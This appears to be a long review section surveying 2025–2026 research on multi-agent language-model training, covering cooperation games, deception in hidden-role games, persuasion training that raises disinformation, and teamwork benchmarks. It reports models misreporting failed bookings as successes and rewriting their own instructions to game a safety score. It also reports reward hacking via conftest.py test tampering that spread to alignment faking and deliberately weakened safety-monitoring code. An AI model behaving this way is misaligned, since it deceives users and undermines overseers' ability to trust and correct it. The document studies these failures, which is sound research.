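Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, asked whether one cooperative agent could change how other agents behave without those agents being trained. They used the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team argue in turn and then vote for black (cooperate) or red (defect). Both teams gain 3 points if both choose black and lose 3 if both choose red. If they differ, the team that chose red gains 6 and the team that chose black loses 6. In three rounds the points are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10, which makes betrayal more tempting.

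Of the seven models the researchers compared, Kimi-K2 was the most cooperative and Qwen3-14B the least. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward from the game, to train Qwen3-14B to imitate arguments for cooperation that Kimi-K2 wrote in 10,000 simulated games. They removed examples that relied on retaliation, so their agent learned to keep arguing for cooperation even after a betrayal, whereas Advantage Alignment teaches agents to punish betrayal.

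The trained agent, placed with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B, raised the share of rounds in which the team cooperated from 24.8% to 62.2%. When it could only announce its vote, without giving reasons, the rate was 38%, so most of the gain came from its arguments. Some of the gain may have come from better general reasoning rather than from learning about cooperation, because an agent fine-tuned on general reasoning problems also raised the rate, to 41%. However, a team of such agents cooperated in only 31% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for a team trained on cooperation.

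More cooperation did not always help the team. Hsing and colleagues say that the opposing team in their main experiments always defected. Against such a team, choosing black (cooperating) loses 6 points, while choosing red (defecting) loses 3. Agents could also be trained to argue for defection, and a single one cut the cooperation rate of a team of Llama models from 62% to 13%.

In Sugarscape, the second environment, 100 agents move around a 20 by 20 grid, gathering sugar and spice. There are no teams or votes. Agents need both resources to survive, but half use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they have to trade. Two neighbours negotiate in private, and each then decides whether to deliver what it promised.

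In a population where every agent had been trained on the Red-Black Game, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% in an unmodified population. This shows that the agents' own behaviour transferred to an unfamiliar game without further training. It does not show that cooperation spreads, because the trained population had no untrained agents to persuade. Agents in both populations had instructions to maximise their own wealth and to treat naive people as opportunities. The trained agents were about three times as wealthy when they died, so cooperating was a better way of following those instructions.

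The researchers separately tested whether the trained agents' behaviour spread in Sugarscape by mixing them into a neutral, unmodified population. Trades between two unmodified agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, 30.2% when trained agents made up 40% of the population and 38.2% when they made up half. An argument reaches the whole team at once in the Red-Black Game, but in Sugarscape it reaches one neighbour, who may already have had several bad trades.

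The transfer was also limited to cooperation. The trained and unmodified models differed by one question out of 1,319 on a standard test of school mathematics, and their scores on a coding test were identical.

### Competitive self-play and reasoning

Purely competitive games have had broader effects, at least on models with little earlier training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The models then took eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning unrelated to the games.

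One model played both sides. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so using the raw results would reward the model for moving first. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues subtracted the average result for that role in that game from each result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win (+1) gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second 1.4. Without this correction, the reasoning the models wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell.

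The table gives average scores on the eight tests. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also had each model imitate 25,000 records of expert play.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
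| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The two more fully trained models gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the larger gain probably came from the base models learning to work through a problem step by step, which the other two could already do. Liu and colleagues did find that the models used habits from the games in mathematics. Late in training, the models went through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematical solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematical solutions.

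Training against an improving opponent seems to have contributed to the gains on the reasoning tests. Models that trained against an unchanging Gemini model went from winning none of their games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on those tests. Liu and colleagues think these models learned to exploit that one opponent.

### What high scores can hide

In cooperative games, self-play scores can be misleading, as in the earlier example of two robots in a corridor. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, shows this with small neural networks that play Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give each other a limited number of hints, and the team can score up to 25 points.

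Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm, averaged 23.89 points with copies of themselves but only 1.86 with agents from separate runs of the same algorithm, because each run had developed its own meanings for hints. Agents trained with another method, OBL, scored 24.10 with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from separate OBL runs, but only 4.44 with agents trained by other methods.

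Language models may be less prone to this because they already share a language with their partners. But the warning still applies to the experiments above. Advantage Alignment scored 41.6 points with "a copy of itself", an agent from the same training run, so the score does not measure how well two separately trained agents would cooperate.

A team can also score highly without cooperating. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game in which each agent must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it must pay a fee and give up a reward of its own to do so. In an automated process, the models then rewrote their own instructions to raise the score. For one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid to help its partner fell from 51.1%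 to 0.3%. It had learned that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

### Deception beyond the game

Winning is an equally poor measure of deception. Mirakhor had 21 language models play *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the crew, and asked the players at fixed points whom they suspected. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with how well a model detected impostors (0.81, where 1 is perfect) but only weakly with how well it deceived others (0.22). Impostors could win by surviving until time ran out, without changing anyone's beliefs. To find out whether training in such games makes a model more deceptive, researchers therefore have to examine what it says, preferably outside the game as well.

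He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, did both. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two other games in which a hidden minority tries to mislead the majority. The model first imitated winning moves by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses alone. One learning copy played alongside unchanging teammates against Google's Gemma-3-27B. Its win rates against Gemma were:

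| Stage of training | The three training games | Three other hidden-role games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The skills carried over to related games at first, but further training eroded most of that gain. The 54.4% figure is also biased upward, because the researchers chose the stopping point that gave the best result on the other games. Ten shorter runs without this selection averaged 45.8%, and a repeat of the main run had fallen back to 38.1% by update 180. Self-play did worse here than training against a fixed opponent, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result. Self-play training collapsed after about 90 updates, when the model began to write until it hit the length limit.

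Training also changed how the model deceived. After imitation, 13% of its speeches as a hidden player contained a statement it knew to be false. After 180 updates, this share had fallen to 8%, while the share casting suspicion on a player it knew to be innocent had risen from 22% to 34%. Unlike a false statement of fact, an accusation usually can't be disproved from the record of the game.

He and colleagues then tested the model on AI-LieDar, in which it acts as an assistant with an incentive to hide bad news. Between the end of imitation and update 240, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of dialogues, while concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers did not change measurably. The preference for deception that is hard to disprove had carried over from the game to ordinary conversation. A count of outright lies alone would have wrongly suggested that training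 made the model more honest.

The model's ability to win by deception did not transfer to a new opponent. Over 180 updates, its win rate as the hidden side rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against a Qwen model that it had not trained against. Its skill at finding hidden players did transfer.

There is less evidence on selfishness. Piche and colleagues measured greed only inside their three games, so it is unknown whether a model that has learned to claim every coin also becomes a less considerate assistant. Some current models start out willing to make sacrifices. In a version of Malenfant's game where helping the partner meant a personal loss, Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. Training these models on their own reward could plausibly weaken that willingness, as it weakened the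 smaller models' initial cooperation.

The same models may behave much worse in another game. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows something that the others don't. Every frontier model tested behaved deceptively, at rates ranging from 6% to 100% and averaging 73%. When the other agents knew that one agent was better informed, but not which one, deception declined in six of eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The paper suggests that models learn the structure of deception from human text and that later reinforcement learning may encourage it wherever it raises the reward. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed in other settings, also reduced deception in this game.

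## Training models to win sales, votes and attention

Fixed rules decided who won the games in the previous section, but sellers and politicians win by pleasing an audience that usually can't check everything they claim. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to please simulated audiences and measured whether the models became less honest. The name comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about races to the bottom, in which competition leaves everyone worse off (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

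### Pitches, speeches and posts

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social-media posts about news articles. El and Zou used 1,024 source texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In every prompt, they asked for accuracy as well as persuasion. For social-media posts, they asked for "the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

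Both models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are small by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters never saw the source text, so an invented detail could influence their choices as much as a true one.

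### Two ways to learn from an audience

The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. The model reads a product description, reasons in writing and produces a pitch. It does this twice.
2. Each of the 20 characters picks one of the two pitches.
3. The researchers keep the pitch that more characters chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.
4. They adjust the model's weights to make the kept text more likely.

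Step 4 minimises the average of −log π(m_y | a) over all the training examples, where a is the source text, m_y is the winning output and π is the probability the model assigns to a text.

A vote only shows which pitch won. The second method, text feedback, also uses the characters' written thoughts, which may mention what they liked or disliked. The model trains on the winning pitch as before, but also learns to predict each character's thoughts about the two pitches. This adds the term −Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2) to the loss, where t_i is the text of character i's thoughts and the sum runs over all 20 characters.

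In both methods, the two pitches come from the same model, which trains on each example only once. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, the model therefore never faces an opponent that learns.

### Gains and harms

In their summary, El and Zou report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains and harms are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competes with its untrained version, so "6.3% more sales" means customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases, mostly from a low starting point.

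The table shows the underlying rates in percent. Each cell gives the results for the untrained model, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback, in that order.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 → 50.1 / 50.5 | 50 → 56.3 / 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 → 52.4 / 53.0 | 50 → 54.2 / 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 / 6.4 |
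| Elections: populism | 26.7 → 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 → 24.5 / 25.0 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 → 55.4 / 57.5 | 50 → 52.8 / 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 / 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 → 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.2 / 1.4 |

The 188.6% rise is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. This is substantial, though about 95% of the posts still passed. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from about 23 to 27 pitches, which is probably noise. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other run.

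The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. For example, the 4.9-point gain in votes came from training Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from training Qwen. Taking both figures from the same run makes little difference, since disinformation rose by 26.2% in that Llama run.

Success and harm did not always rise together. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell. Qwen's pitches sold hardly any better, but their rate of misrepresentation rose. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Harm fell in seven of the 20 combinations of model, method and measure, compared with two of 20 for the original audience. Populism and misrepresentation still rose in every combination. Election disinformation did not change on average, and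 encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The flagged deception can account for only a small part of the extra sales. Training Llama with text feedback added about 0.3 misleading pitches per 100. Even if each of these turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. For Qwen's posts, deception could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained. Unless the detectors missed most of the deception, the models mainly learned to write more appealingly and added some false details in the process.

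### What the detectors count

GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as the one that simulated the audience, judged every message. Its instructions defined the harms quite narrowly. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. The detector correctly flagged a trained model's post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the source article reported at least 78. But it would miss an invented quotation and might flag a harmless calculation. The populism detector looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which an honest candidate can also use.

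El and Zou checked each detector by hand on ten flagged and ten unflagged messages. They agreed with each detector on 18 of the 20, except the one for encouragement of unsafe acts, where they agreed on 16. Such a small sample gives little evidence about how much deception the detectors miss. Suppose 5% of unflagged sales pitches were misleading, about twice the rate the detector found in Llama's pitches. A random sample of ten unflagged pitches would still contain no misleading ones 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

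Similar detectors have made many errors. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, used one on emails between rival vending agents. The agents proposed price-fixing and made false claims without being trained to compete. On 50 emails that a person had also labelled, the detector caught 57% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. Even if every pitch were honest, a detector with that false-alarm rate would flag about as many as GPT-4o flagged for the untrained Llama model.

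These errors affect the absolute rates more than the change during training, because a detector that makes the same mistakes before and after training adds a similar number of false alarms to both counts. Grading errors are very unlikely to explain the rise in Qwen's social-media disinformation, which the detector's three runs put at 1.6% to 1.8% before training and 4.7% to 4.9% after text feedback. The small differences in sales and unsafe encouragement are much less certain.

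### Would a real audience object?

El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. So the persuasive style also works on people. The test did not show whether people would penalise false claims, because the participants, like the simulated customers, could not check them. El and Zou suggest that real users who know something about the subject might penalise made-up claims, which would make training on their feedback less harmful.

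*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had language models argue with people for or against conspiracy theories. The models were allowed to lie, and they changed beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

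### Is a rival necessary?

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. During training, the model competes only against another of its own drafts. Developers have long trained chatbots in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without treating that as a market. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to train the same model in three ways: on ratings of single pitches, on choices between its own drafts, and against another seller that is also learning. El and Zou did only the second. They also didn't train a model on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

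An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained a small Llama model without a rival, using simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training ran for several rounds, each using rated conversations with the latest version of the model. In one setting, the booking tool returned an error when the model tried to book a ticket for a user. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had returned. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

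In another setting, the model played a therapist. Only 2% of the users responded well to encouragement of harmful habits, but the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase in either. Using a second language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

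Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would have this effect. It does show that training for approval can produce deception without competition. In both experiments, the judge could not see the relevant facts.

El and Zou also had their two trained versions of Llama sell against each other, and the version trained with text feedback won 50.5% of the time. So when both sellers train, almost all of the advantage disappears, but any extra misrepresentation stays. The paper's title refers to this race to the bottom among the companies that deploy the models. A company whose competitors train their models this way loses sales if it doesn't do the same, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

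Competition might also reduce deception if rivals expose each other's lies. In hide-and-seek, hiders learned to stop an exploit because it hurt them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026), pairs of models bid for contracts, each with a private profile of its real abilities. When each model submitted a single bid without being told it could deceive, 84% to 94% of sessions contained a false claim. When the models could question each other over several rounds, 80% to 92% did. The questioning may have helped so little because the rivals couldn't see each other's profiles.

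Those rates are far higher than the 1% to 8% in El and Zou's untrained models, even though GPT-4o was the judge in both cases. The models and definitions differ, but so does the incentive to deceive. Many bidders presumably fell short of what the client wanted and could gain by hiding it, while a model describing a smartwatch didn't need to make anything up. A model's situation may therefore affect its honesty more than a round of training like El and Zou's. Ying and colleagues also let the models rewrite their own instructions after a session. In the version that permitted deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made false claims more often.

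### Cheating on code without competitors

El and Zou call their result emergent misalignment, a term that usually means bad behaviour across many tasks after training on a narrow one. But they tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained on, so it is unclear whether a model that learned to oversell electronics would also become less honest on other tasks.

Anthropic looked for this kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Their model had no rivals and no audience to persuade. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the procedure, which they reproduced at the UK AI Security Institute:

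1. The model learns about several ways of cheating on programming tasks. It reads about them either in its prompt or in invented documents, such as blog posts, that the researchers add to its training data. One method uses a file called conftest.py, which a popular testing tool loads automatically and which can change how the tests behave.
2. The model trains by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these methods earn the same reward as a correct solution.
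3. The researchers test the model in other situations. They ask about its goals, for example, or give it an opportunity to disrupt a monitoring system or to frame a colleague.

The programming tasks came from the environments Anthropic uses to train Claude. When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on all the tests of misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Nobody had trained it to do what these tests measure. In half of its responses to simple questions such as "What are your goals?", the model reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety research, it deliberately produced a weaker tool for detecting misbehaviour 12% of the time (Evoke Security, 2025).

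These numbers are much larger than the changes El and Zou found, but the two studies are hard to compare directly. Anthropic gave its model descriptions of the cheats and chose tasks where they would work, while El and Zou's models came up with false claims on their own, despite instructions not to make any. The Anthropic result is still better evidence of a change in general behaviour, because the misconduct appeared in situations that were not part of the training.

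### Does the effect replicate?

Golechha and colleagues used four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the cheats, all four learned to use them. When information about the cheats came only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that learned from documents, the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. One test, on framing a colleague, accounted for most of this misbehaviour, with rates from 15% to 65%. A version of the smaller Olmo model that trained on the same tasks without an opportunity to cheat also became slightly more likely to misbehave.

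For two models, training on the documents raised the rate before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Part of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating. The timing in other experiments suggests that the cheating itself also matters. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to exploit the reward. It did not rise in runs where the models never learned to do this.

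Related work has found that models that learn to cheat at harmless tasks can also misbehave in other settings. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes experiments by Taylor and colleagues in which models trained to cheat at tasks such as writing poetry later generated fantasies about setting up dictatorships. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* reports that models learned to exploit flaws in five games and then used similar strategies in new tasks. Other models learned these strategies when trained on the first models' outputs.

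### Three remedies

The most obvious remedy is to make cheating impossible, but finding every flaw in a large collection of tasks is difficult. Anthropic also tried ordinary safety training, in which people's ratings of the model's answers determine the reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. This is arguably worse than an obvious failure, since people who test the model mainly by chatting with it would conclude the problem was solved. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide the behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

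The third remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked best. During training, the researchers told the model cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated just as much, but its behaviour on the other tests was no worse than that of a model that had never learned to cheat. Telling the model to cheat at every opportunity had this effect, but the model also learned to cheat more often. A milder instruction, which said the task was "just to make the grading script pass", was equally effective. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

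Anthropic's explanation is that the model learns something about what kind of agent it is. Training it to cheat when cheating is forbidden also strengthens other behaviour it associates with rule-breaking, such as sabotage and lying, but permitted cheating doesn't have those associations. Similarly, people don't usually distrust a friend for lying in a party game. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on invented documents to believe that exploiting rewards was compatible with good behaviour. The models defended this view even in debate, but it did not protect them from the wider misbehaviour as the instruction in the prompt did.

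Allowing a model to lie during training may not always keep the training from affecting its behavior elsewhere, either. In He and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, lying was part of the game, yet the trained model became more evasive in ordinary conversation.

### Reward or company?

In both studies, the model could earn its reward without following its instructions, because the grader checked the wrong thing or had no access to the facts. Anthropic's model worked alone, and El and Zou's competed only with its own second draft, so neither study shows that the presence of other agents corrupts a model. The narrow reward seems to be the source of the distortion. Other agents can add to the problem by giving developers a reason to keep using such a reward. They could also help if they can check a model's claims and have a reason to do so.

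El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the facts, but training rewarded some messages that did not. If Anthropic's explanation is correct, this is more dangerous than training with an instruction that permits exaggeration, because the model learns to do something it was told not to do. Permitting exaggeration might keep the habit from spreading to other tasks, though customers would still receive exaggerated claims. Researchers could test this by training the same model under each instruction and running Anthropic's tests on both versions.

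## Benchmarks that score teamwork over long tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026, ALEM and AgentWorld, measure how well models work as a team in a game world without further training. In both, teams did much worse when their members could not communicate. Most of the models tested were small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of what makes teamwork hard than of what current models can do.

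### ALEM's joint tasks

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, which extends Craftax, the survival game mentioned earlier. A warrior, a forager and a miner explore nine generated levels, where they gather resources, trade, craft tools, build shelters and fight monsters. At each step, a language model reads a description of what its agent can see and picks one action. It can also send its teammates a message and write notes to itself. An episode can last 10,000 steps.

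In every new world, the software randomly picks some targets, such as a tree or a monster, that call for more than one agent. There are two kinds of joint task:

- **Synchronous tasks.** Two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same step. Some of these tasks pay nothing to an agent that acts alone, while others pay a little to one agent and more to a group.
- **Handovers.** One agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a time limit.

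A single number, α, sets the difficulty. An agent that attempts a job outside its role succeeds with probability 1 − α, so a forager doing the miner's work succeeds 70% of the time on Easy (α = 0.3) but only 10% on Hard (α = 0.9). A higher α also shortens the time limit for handovers and makes tasks more likely to require the whole team. Hard therefore tests coordination more strictly, while the map and the number of joint tasks stay the same.

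### What a score of 6% means

Each achievement earns its reward once per episode, whichever agent gets it. A team can earn at most 217 points for ordinary achievements and 159 for joint ones, or 376 in total. The normalised return is the team's points divided by this total. On Hard, for example, three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the ordinary points (about 30) and 17.5% of the joint points (about 28), so their normalised return was 58/376, or 15.4%.

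Thirteen models played the game without any training on it, each in a team of its own copies. They were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, three Gemma 4 models, six Qwen models and two Llama models. No Claude model took part. The table shows some of the results on Hard, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Team | Ordinary points | Joint points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
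| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| Small agents trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

Nobody gets close to 100%, so the average of about 6% is better than it sounds. The researchers scored only 22.1% in their one two-hour session, though they had time for just 455 steps and none of their characters died. The average also includes many small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest score at 0.9%.

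The trained agents in the table are small neural networks that learned the game by trial and error. On Easy they beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21.4% to 18.1%, but on Hard Gemini matched them without any practice. Gemini did better at joint construction, earning 7% of the available construction reward while the trained agents earned none. Joint construction requires agents to collect materials, make tools, meet at a site and build at the same moment. Trial and error rarely produces such a long sequence by chance, whereas a language model has presumably learned about building from its training text.

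Skill at the game doesn't reliably predict skill at teamwork. GPT-5.4 was second only to Gemini at ordinary tasks but did worse at joint tasks than the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. It traded more than any other model, so it wasn't ignoring its teammates, but it seldom managed the kinds of cooperation that need timing.

The language models' average score hardly changed with difficulty (6.1% on Easy and Medium, 6.2% on Hard), while the trained agents' score fell as difficulty increased. Tessera and colleagues think most of the language models coordinate too rarely for stricter requirements to make much difference.

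### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

The researchers removed one ability at a time from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, to see which abilities coordination depends on. Each cell shows the percentage of joint points on Hard, then the percentage of ordinary points.

| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 / 13.8 | 8.8 / 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 / 11.6 | 3.8 / 8.3 |
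| No notes | 13.1 / 13.6 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 / 10.3 | 5.5 / 4.6 |

Without messages, both models lost more than half of their joint points but few or none of their ordinary ones. Losing the notes hurt only Gemini's coordination. A likely reason is that Gemini used its notes to plan, with entries such as which step to hand over wood, while Gemma mostly wrote down facts that it would see again in the next step anyway. Both versions without notes could still read their last eight observations and actions, so this was not a test of agents with no memory at all. Reasoning helped with everything. (The researchers could turn it off completely for Gemma but only reduce it for Gemini.)

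The models also needed to know what the joint tasks required. Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% of the joint points when given ALEM's coordination rules and cues about each target, but 0.7% when given only the ordinary Craftax rules. The main scores therefore measure how well a team carries out cooperation that the instructions describe, and are little evidence of whether the team would discover the need to cooperate.

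All six teams that combined different models earned fewer joint points than their members averaged in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five earned more ordinary points. Joint scores also varied with roles. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models earned 5.0% of the joint points with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% when the three rotated roles and Gemini became the miner. The lower joint scores of mixed teams are consistent with copies of one model finding each other's messages and timing easier to predict, but six teams are too few to establish the cause.

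### AgentWorld's supply chains

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents specific tasks in an online role-playing game. In one of the simplest, a lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard who owns a bead combines it with five sticks to make a magic staff. People wrote 100 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced 100 variants, many of them harder. Each agent takes one action per round and sees only its own surroundings and the team chat. A task allows 25 to 55 rounds. Single commands handle a whole fight or harvest, so that agents spend their turns deciding what to do rather than finding their way around.

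Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the original tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini completed 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B completed 20%. The same models completed only 10% to 26% of the variants.

Shu and colleagues also measured how much of a team's effort was useful. They had another language model trace backwards from the final success to find every action that contributed to it. By this measure, 32% of Gemini's actions contributed, which the researchers describe as massive inefficiency. But most of the apparent waste is the failure rate counted a second time, because a failed task scores zero however sensible the actions in it were. Gemini completed 52% of the tasks, and about 61% of its actions in those tasks contributed, which gives the overall figure of 32%.

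Several further tests used Gemini 3 Flash:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team without chat, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team without chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Normal team | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator who reads every message | 60.0% |

These differences are imprecise. The 52% comes from all 100 tasks, but most of the other percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 34 or 35 (28.6% is 10 of 35), which suggests they come from smaller subsets. If so, the human plan changed the result by only about two tasks, which is too few to conclude that plans do harm. The gap between teams with and without chat is much larger.

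Agents need to communicate in both benchmarks, but in AgentWorld, sending more messages didn't necessarily lead to better results. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and came third, while Gemini sent 11 and came first. Shu and colleagues found 61 faulty messages in Gemini's chats, 38% of which were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the staff was finished. Close coordination was also difficult in both benchmarks. In AgentWorld, the tasks that the researchers classed as coordination had an average success rate of 12%.

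The success rates can't be compared. Shu and colleagues adjusted each task's round limit after trial runs to make the task difficult but feasible, whereas ALEM's maximum includes everything achievable in the game. AgentWorld is also much shorter than ALEM. When the researchers cut the limit from 50 rounds to 10 on 35 tasks, Gemini's success rate fell from 54.3% to 37.1%, so about two thirds of the successes needed no more than ten rounds.

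### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers teamwork on real software. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine, and all had identical instructions, with no assigned roles. They coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings there, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether a reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that had no contact with one another, each of which searched an assigned part of the code. The cost is in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. With Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

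| Method | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |
| Separate agents | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |

The team seems to have been three times as efficient, but the two groups searched different places. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, which the separate agents were told to focus on. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two groups' cost per flaw comparable. The forum may have helped, since agents built their own tools and began to specialise, but the team's freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find could explain much of the difference. A cleaner test would give separate agents the same freedom. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is the best argument for now for using both methods.

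The choice of model mattered a great deal. A team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

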